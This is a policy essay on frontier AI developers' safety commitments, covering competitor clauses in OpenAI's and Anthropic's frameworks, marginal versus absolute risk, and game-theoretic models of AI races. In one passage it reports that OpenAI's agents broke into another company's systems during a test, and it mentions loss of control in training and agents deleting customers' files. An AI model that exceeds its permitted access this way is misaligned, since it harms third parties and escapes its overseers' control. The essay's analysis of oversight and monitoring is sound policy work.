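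Days after the proposal, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

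OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had originally wanted federal oversight.

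Without a role for government, the plan lacks the part of FINRA's design that matters most for independence. An industry body could still assign reviewers and pay them from members' dues, so no company could choose its own. But the members would collectively control the budget, and they share an interest in standards that none of them finds too burdensome. A company that received a damning report could also resign, though a public resignation would be embarrassing.

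In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, Steele (2026) argues from the record of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht quotes, says outside testers can find a model's flaws before release but can't change a company's behaviour without standards for measurement, ways to report failed checks to the right people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

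Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests and use independent reviewers, but governments would set the requirements, provide oversight and make the most consequential decisions.

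## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

Until there is a standards body that holds all its members to the same rules, each developer decides for itself how to respond when a rival is more careless or more careful than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have written part of their answer into their safety frameworks. A competitor clause changes what a developer must do depending on what its rivals do. A loosening clause lets the developer lower its safeguards because a rival's are weak. A tightening clause requires it to do more because its rivals are careful, or because it is far enough ahead to wait.

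### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has a loosening clause in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers what it would do if another frontier developer built or released a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. The danger to the world could then rise so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, on three conditions:

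- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, with filters that stop only one dangerous request in ten. OpenAI could confirm this by testing the model. But it could stay more protective than that rival with filters that stopped only two in ten. The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the protection, and OpenAI estimates that risk itself. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to consult the rival, a government or an outside reviewer before it acts.

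When OpenAI published the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but OpenAI would still have to meet all three conditions.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from their models when it reviews safeguards. None of the three conditions apply to this review. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards partly because its rivals are careless, without announcing an adjustment, although it promises to publish its reasons for a release. But a careless rival can't change whether a model counts as High in biology, because OpenAI measures that against the tools available in 2021.

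In September 2026, OpenAI explained why it could release Astra, its first Critical model. It based its case on Astra's refusals, monitoring and alignment tests, and did not appeal to its rivals' conduct.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains three tightening clauses. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

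| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it has done so |
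| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic judges the evidence in all three scenarios. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

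Anthropic's commitment to wait when it is in the lead makes sense because a company loses little by waiting when nobody is close behind. But such a lead may be rare. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The policy doesn't define "soon", so a rival four months behind might count as close, in which case Anthropic has no duty to wait. Otherwise, the duty ends once the rival has nearly caught up.

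Anthropic's commitment to delay when competitors have strong safety measures doesn't apply if even one competitor with a highly capable model lacks them. Suppose three competitors have such models, but only two can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic then has no duty to delay until it matches those two. Neither of the clauses that can require a delay would apply in a close race between careful and careless developers, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

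The commitment to match a better safeguard is less demanding but should apply more often. If a rival found a cheap way to catch more misbehaving AI agents, Anthropic would have to try to match that result, whether or not anyone had a highly capable model. Williams and Freund consider the commitment a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it.

Amodei describes an informal version of the same pressure, which he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead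 the other companies about what matters to recruits.

### What happens when a developer doesn't know

Developers usually know little about each other's security or internal testing, so it matters what a clause requires when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't. Anthropic has to delay a model only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, or clear evidence that they are far behind, so it has no duty to delay when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter under uncertainty, even though it is the one that permits loosening.

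Anthropic's earlier policies worked more like OpenAI's. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

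Williams and Freund point out that before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Loosening clauses rely on the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. A developer's absolute risk is the risk that remains from its own models, whatever other developers do. Its marginal risk is what those models add to the risk that other developers' models already create. The two can be almost equal or very different, depending on how the harm would happen.

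Suppose five developers each have a model that could help a terrorist, who has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if at least one of the models is unguarded. If only one developer adds strong safeguards, the terrorist uses another model and the risk is still 10%. So when all five models are unguarded, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk, even though the total risk is 10%.

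Now suppose the danger is an accident, such as a developer losing control of a model during training. Each of the five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%. If one developer stops, the total risk falls to 7.8%. That reduction of 1.8 percentage points is nearly all of the developer's own 2%.

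| Developers that add full safeguards or stop | Total risk from the terrorist | Total risk from accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.6% |
| One | 10% | 7.8% |
| Four | 10% | 2% |
| All five | 0% | 0% |

A developer can reasonably defend itself by arguing that its model adds little marginal risk when criminals could get the same help elsewhere. That defense doesn't work for the developer's own accidents, because a rival's careless training doesn't make the developer's model any safer.

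Even for misuse, the defence that an unguarded model adds no risk works only if competitors' unguarded models are just as useful to an attacker. If the leading developer's model would give a terrorist a 15% chance of success and the others 10%, leaving it unguarded adds 5 percentage points. The defence is therefore weakest for the company with the most capable model.

Neither company limits its rules on marginal risk to misuse. OpenAI's clause also covers AI self-improvement, where a main danger is that people lose control of the AI. The condition on overall risk should stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards against this loss of control, provided it estimates the risk correctly. Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk for each kind of threat separately, which should help readers notice if it uses marginal risk to excuse a danger that only Anthropic can reduce.

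### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

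If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The LTBT can therefore veto the report, although it has no veto over changes to the policy itself.

The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The two executives could present marginal risk as a supporting point and so avoid needing approval. But the LTBT receives every Risk Report and the internal feedback on it, so its trustees could see how much the case depended on marginal risk, and they could object.

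Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If a pause by Anthropic would make its rivals more careful, part of the risk they pose is avoidable, and Anthropic should not treat it as fixed. The definition therefore depends on how rivals would respond to a pause.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic explains in the introduction to its policy why it no longer promises to pause on its own. Its argument has four stated premises and one that it leaves implicit:

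1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers.
2. If one developer paused to add protections, others might continue without strong ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
5. These losses could do more harm than the pause prevented.

Anthropic concludes that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

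Few people would deny that total risk is what matters, but it includes the developer's own share. In the accident example, total risk falls by almost a fifth when one developer stops, even if nobody else changes anything.

**Whether rivals would continue.** Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem. Rivals have also shown some willingness to slow down. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also accepted monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according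 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI, however, was responding to its own accident, not to a competitor's pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced a delay in November, OpenAI echoed its call for guardrails the same day. But a company gives up much less by calling for guardrails than by stopping work. Nobody knows how rivals would respond to a long pause by one leading company, because no leading company has tried one.

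The belief that other developers would carry on if one paused can also be self-fulfilling. If every developer holds it, none pauses, and each can cite the others' continued work as proof.

**Who would set the pace.** Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's main objection to Anthropic's strategy is that racing at the front pushes others to race too, and he argues that the company could promote better practices from second place. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. If Anthropic puts pressure on its rivals, its absence might slow them down, but they would still have each other to race against if several of them are within months of one another.

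A company that stops training new models can still do safety research on the ones it has. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. But a developer that paused alone for that long would have older models to study and probably less money for the research. The premise that pausing alone hinders safety research is therefore plausible for a pause of years but weak for one of weeks.

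In the accident example, if one developer stops, each of the other four would have to become about a quarter more dangerous, with its risk rising from 2% to 2.5%, to bring the total risk back to 9.6%. That could happen if the company that stopped had been producing safety techniques that all the others used, but it is much less likely during a short pause.

The argument against pausing alone is stronger if the company that pauses is safer than its rivals. If its own risk were 1%, its rivals' risk would only have to rise to about 2.25% to cancel the benefit of pausing. Anthropic therefore has a better case if it is more careful than its competitors, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is.

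### What Anthropic's delay in November shows

Anthropic has since tested part of its own argument by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic was not responding to an accident, but wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

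Anthropic paused general releases as a separate step because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, interprets the pause as an attempt to nudge other companies into calling for a larger halt.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem worried. This is some evidence that a solo delay need not be ruinous, but one morning's share price doesn't measure the financial effect of a year-long delay. The delay was also only part of what the company gave up, since it was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to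 safety and security work.

The delay may have been a small sacrifice partly because it achieved little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this wait to have more effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

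Lifland wants a much bigger pause. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Both men think the US can't ignore China, but Lifland is more hopeful that a pause could help bring about a deal.

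Other critics focus on who gets to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. That is a good reason to be wary when a company argues that it should carry on. Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, but say that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development. He had already written in September that companies would need government support to coordinate, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

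The argument against pausing alone is a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause that no other company would join, but a poor reason not to promise a short one. Anthropic could commit to delay a model by up to six weeks if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did. It has now shown that it can withstand such a delay.

### When two developers misread each other

Loosening clauses carry another danger if several developers adopt them, because errors in testing each other's models could lead them all to weaken their safeguards. Suppose companies A and B each have a clause like OpenAI's and filters that stop 90% of dangerous requests. Each company's tests underrate the other's filters by 20 percentage points, perhaps because the testers mistake harmless answers for dangerous ones. Each then believes the other's filters stop only 70% of dangerous requests, and lowers its own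 to 75% to stay 5 points above that.

| Step | What the company believes | The truth | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thinks B stops 70% | B stops 90% | A lowers its filters to 75% |
| 2 | B thinks A stops 55% | A stops 75% | B lowers its filters to 60% |
| 3 | A thinks B stops 40% | B stops 60% | A lowers its filters to 45% |
| 4 | B thinks A stops 25% | A stops 45% | B lowers its filters to 30% |

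Each reduction leaves the company that makes it with weaker filters than its rival. The company breaks its own condition without knowing it, because it thinks it is still the more careful of the two. Two companies that started out careful have now removed most of their protection.

Accurate information would stop the slide, because two companies can't both be more protective than each other. If B learned after the first step that A's filters stopped 75% of requests, B might weaken its own filters so that they stopped 80%. Once A found out, its own clause would require it to strengthen its filters so that they stopped more than 80%.

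OpenAI's conditions would help here. If A had to confirm its finding rigorously, it might discover that its test was faulty. If A announced the adjustment, B could reply that its own filters were much better than A believed. The condition on overall risk might also reveal the problem, but only if each company compared its new safeguards with its original ones. A company that looked only at its latest change might find each change too small to matter.

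Tightening clauses fail in a different way, by never taking effect. Suppose companies A and B each promise to strengthen their safeguards once they have strong evidence that the other's are strong. If both have strong safeguards but keep the details secret, neither gets that evidence, so neither has to improve. The safeguards don't get weaker, but both companies miss an improvement they would have been willing to make together. Anthropic acknowledges that its clauses depend on other developers showing clearly that they put safety first.

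Both problems would be smaller if the same evaluator had access to both companies. Amodei calls evaluators with employee-like access "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". An evaluator working at both A and B could tell each company how well the other's filters performed without revealing how they worked, if both companies allowed it to share that.

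## The incentive to leave a commitment

An evaluator with access to two companies could stop them from weakening their safeguards by mistake, but not from doing so deliberately. A developer bears the whole burden of its own safeguards, while everyone shares the benefit, including its competitors. It may therefore gain by leaving a commitment that the others keep.

### Four ways out

A developer can exit a commitment in three ways. It can withdraw openly, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2011. It can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Or it can let the promise lapse. The 2023 White House pledges, for example, could end without an announcement once regulation replaces them.

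A developer can also break a commitment without formally leaving it. Six of the original Seoul signatories missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, and the pledge had no procedure for expelling them. This is a breach rather than a withdrawal, but it puts a rival that keeps its own promise at the same disadvantage.

Open withdrawal is the most conspicuous of the four ways to leave a commitment, so a company that wants to leave has good reason to choose another. A rewrite attracts attention if the company publishes its changes, but the company can present the new text as an improvement, which it may be. Non-performance can go unnoticed for years if the promise concerns something outsiders can't see, such as the security of model weights. The number of developers that signed a pledge is therefore a poor measure of how many still follow it.

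### When a group of promise-keepers is stable

Economists first worked out when such a group holds together by studying cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry in which some firms agree to produce less so that the price rises. The other firms sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than the members. A member that leaves can also sell as much as it likes, but its departure lowers the price, and in a small industry this can cost the firm more than it gains from the extra sales.

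A group is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that when the number of identical firms is finite, at least one size of group meets both conditions. In their worked example, the only stable size is three. With five firms, each of the three members earns about 0.137 in the example's units and would earn only slightly less, 0.136, by leaving. Each outsider earns 0.151 and would earn 0.149 by joining.

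Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked a similar question about treaties, which no third party can enforce. He found that a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource it is meant to protect.

The same reasoning applies to safety promises. Suppose that keeping a set of safeguards costs a developer 2.5. Each developer that keeps them gives all five developers in the industry, itself included, a benefit of 1, because accidents become rarer and the public trusts AI more. Members keep their safeguards only while their total benefit minus their cost is above 0, which is what each developer would get if none had safeguards.

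With three members, each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and each outsider gets 3. If one member left, the remaining two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each by continuing, so they would abandon the commitment too, and the member that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 3. A group of three is stable because nobody gains by joining or leaving.

Groups of more than three members shrink to three. A member of a group of five could leave and get 4 instead of 2.5, and the other four would carry on because they would still get 1.5 each. One of those four could then leave and get 3 instead of 1.5. The departures stop there because the next one would end the arrangement.

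A developer can also lose customers if safeguards delay its products or block legitimate requests. Suppose each member loses 0.5 in sales to each outsider. Three members would now lose 1 each to the two outsiders and end up with −0.5, so they would abandon the commitment. Four members would lose only 0.5 each and end up with 1. The one outsider would get 4 from the members' safeguards and 2 in sales, for a total of 6.

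| Developers keeping safeguards | Each keeper | Each non-keeper | Each keeper, with lost sales | Each non-keeper, with gained sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | **0.5** | **3** | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | **1** | **6** |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | – |

Competition for customers has raised the stable group size, in bold, from three to four, but it has also made the group harder to form. If only three of the five developers are willing to take part, they will keep their safeguards in the first case and drop them in the second. Every developer would also much rather be the outsider with 6 than a member with 1, so all five may hold out for that position, and then no group forms.

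### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the rest of the group gives up when one member leaves. D'Aspremont and colleagues didn't need it, because in their model the remaining members carry on and set a new, lower price, which hurts the firm that left. In the safeguards example, only the collapse of the group hurts a developer that leaves. If the others carried on, a member of the group of three could leave and get 2 instead of 0.5. No group of any size would be stable, because leaving would always save 2.5 and lose only 1. With lost sales included, the gain from leaving would rise from 1.5 to 3.5, because the developer would stop losing customers to outsiders and start taking them from members.

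Giving up would be in the remaining members' interest, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause resembles this. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But Anthropic kept many of its other safeguards. A company may also keep its safeguards because its founders or staff believe in them, or because it hopes the departing member will return. A member can therefore leave more safely when the remaining members are more conscientious.

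The example also assumes that the developers are identical and can see what the others do, but developers often can't see each other's safeguards. It counts only the developers' gains. If the safeguards also protect billions of other people, a group that is stable for its members may be far smaller than would be best for everyone else.

A stable group also achieves less in a larger industry. With five developers, the stable group of three achieves 60% of what the developers could gain if all of them kept their safeguards. With twenty developers and no lost sales, the stable group is still three, but it achieves only 15% of the possible gain. Barrett describes the same problem with treaties, so it helps that there are few frontier AI developers.

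If a safeguard costs a developer 0.5, loses it no sales and gives it a benefit of 1, the developer will keep it whatever the others do, because the benefit exceeds the cost. Low costs may be why promises to publish reports have lasted better than Anthropic's pledge to pause.

### Models of an AI race

Being first may be worth far more to a developer than a few lost sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

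A team's willingness to take risks depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies their formulas to a race in which dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

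| Enmity | What teams know about capabilities | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everything | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everything | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowing how far along each team is. A leader that knows its closest rival is just behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. If the teams don't know their positions, each one weighs the danger against an average chance of winning.

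However, the teams choose their level of safety only once, and can't make agreements or respond to each other later. The model therefore shows how strong the temptation is, but not whether a promise could overcome it. The first team also wins the whole prize, which is a strong assumption for an industry where several companies sell similar AI models.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added promises and punishments. In their model, two teams work towards a large prize over many rounds. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, but a team that chooses it may suffer a setback that destroys its winnings. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

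If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the results fall into three ranges:

- Below a risk of about 33%, the two teams earn more if both are unsafe, and both become unsafe.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would earn more if both were safe, but they still become unsafe.
- Above about 78%, they become safe without any outside pressure.

Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to work safely. A team that breaks its promise loses speed as a punishment, while a team that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful teams keep their promise if the other team has also promised, punish it if it cheats, and work unsafely if it refuses to promise. Unsafe work becomes much less common. But when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams break their promises.

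These results support promises backed by effective punishments, which frontier developers' pledges mostly lack. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts as one way to enforce such agreements. They count unsafe work as beneficial in the lowest range because they include only the teams' earnings. People outside the race would be unlikely to agree if the setback were a catastrophe with a 30% chance of happening.

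Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe work, worth one step of progress, and unsafe work, worth one and a half steps. A player who always chose unsafe work and won or tied faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback, depending on the version of the game.

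The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponents' choices did. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker.

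Since the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, other experiments need to confirm them. The players weren't running companies, and the risks they took could harm nobody else. Still, the results suggest that one developer's exit could lead others to follow, even if the danger to each of them stays the same.

### Would developers hold back if they trusted each other?

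In the five-developer example, each developer does best if it drops its safeguards while the other four keep theirs. Some researchers think the AI race is instead an assurance problem, in which each developer would hold back if it were sure the others would, and races only because it isn't sure.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about the US and China. If building superintelligence might lead to war, loss of human control or upheaval in a country's own political system, then neither state gains by building it while the other holds back. Both would prefer that neither built it. But if one state races, the other is better off racing too, so they can end up either both holding back or both racing.

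Companies have different interests from states, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the argument can hold even for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by developing no faster than safety research allows.

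In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster than under pacing by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, this extra growth is worth the risk, and the firms can't sustain pacing. A firm whose rival always races would give up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth by slowing down, so it will keep racing unless the rate of disaster is above 1.

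Between 0.5 and 1, both firms race if each expects the other to race, but both slow down, and are better off, if each expects the other to slow down as long as it does the same. A firm can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down first. When Fudenberg and Koh set the rate at 0.9, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing lost about 1.5% of its value compared with racing from the start.

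This result is only partly reassuring. The firms in the model ignore harm to anyone else, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would not accept. The result also depends on the firms roughly agreeing on how large the risk is, and real developers may not.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In this example, a firm that can hide its newest model for six months can race for that long before its rival responds, gaining a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Frontier developers can respond because they release models every few months, so the case for openness is stronger for them, except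 perhaps in a final sprint for a decisive lead.

Whether developers face an assurance problem also depends on the kind of danger. If the danger is again the terrorist who can use any unguarded model, the five developers now get a benefit of 5 each if all of them keep their safeguards and nothing if even one doesn't. Each would then get 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by taking part. A developer that left would get nothing from the safeguards and at most 2 in sales taken from the other four, so it would stay even if it expected the others to keep their safeguards after it left. But no developer would want to be the only one with safeguards, so each needs assurance that all the others will keep theirs. If the danger is accidents, each developer's safeguards help separately, and developers are again tempted to leave.

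In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies said that AI development needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, government regulation. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. But Amodei wrote that limiting the rate of progress required coordination across the industry.

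Companies with an assurance problem would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted its rivals to slow down while it carried on. The two would behave differently only after every developer had slowed down and could verify that the others had too. If a developer still kept its promise then, that would be good evidence for the assurance view.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries made safety commitments after disasters, with very different results. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. For years, the association did not require outside certification or set explicit penalties for members that fell short.

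King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies, based on the emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. However, companies chose whether to join, so members might have differed from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used statistical methods to correct for this. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

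One explanation is that companies relied on the programme's good name instead of improving. In that case, they had abandoned the commitment while remaining members, which is the hardest form of exit for outsiders to detect.

But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that the programme cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. The members apparently kept the promises that protected themselves. If AI developers are similar, they will work harder to stop their agents from deleting customers' files than to prevent harm that falls mostly on the public.

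American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to it. INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years and grade it, and the chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

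INPO's influence also depends on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut plants down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had shown that it would act.

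A reactor operator can hardly leave INPO, because it would lose its insurance and alarm its regulator. It also gains little by cutting corners. When INPO began, most utilities had regional monopolies, so a careful operator lost no customers to a careless one. This matches the case without lost sales in the five-developer example. The operators also knew that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a reason to care about the worst performer.

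American reactors became more reliable in the decades after 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the government tightened its own rules over the same period. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that INPO succeeded. Even if INPO did work, it is a poor precedent for a voluntary AI pledge because AI developers, unlike reactor operators, compete for the same customers and have no insurer or regulator with similar power over them.

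### What leaving costs a developer

A developer that breaks its promises may still lose the support of staff and customers and damage its reputation. The prospect of these losses could keep members from leaving a group even if the others would carry on without them. In the example with lost sales, a member of a group of five gains 3.5 by leaving, so it would stay if leaving also caused it losses of 4.

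AI researchers are scarce, and some care a great deal about safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, Amodei called for a slowdown. The resignation may have added to the pressure on him, but the reasons he gives in his essay are how fast AI was improving itself and the Hugging Face incident.

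A resignation also hurts a company more if the employee can join a more careful rival. Coxon had already moved from one leading developer to another, and the second disappointed him too. If every developer weakens its promises at about the same time, unhappy staff have nowhere better to go within the industry, and each developer has less reason to fear losing them.

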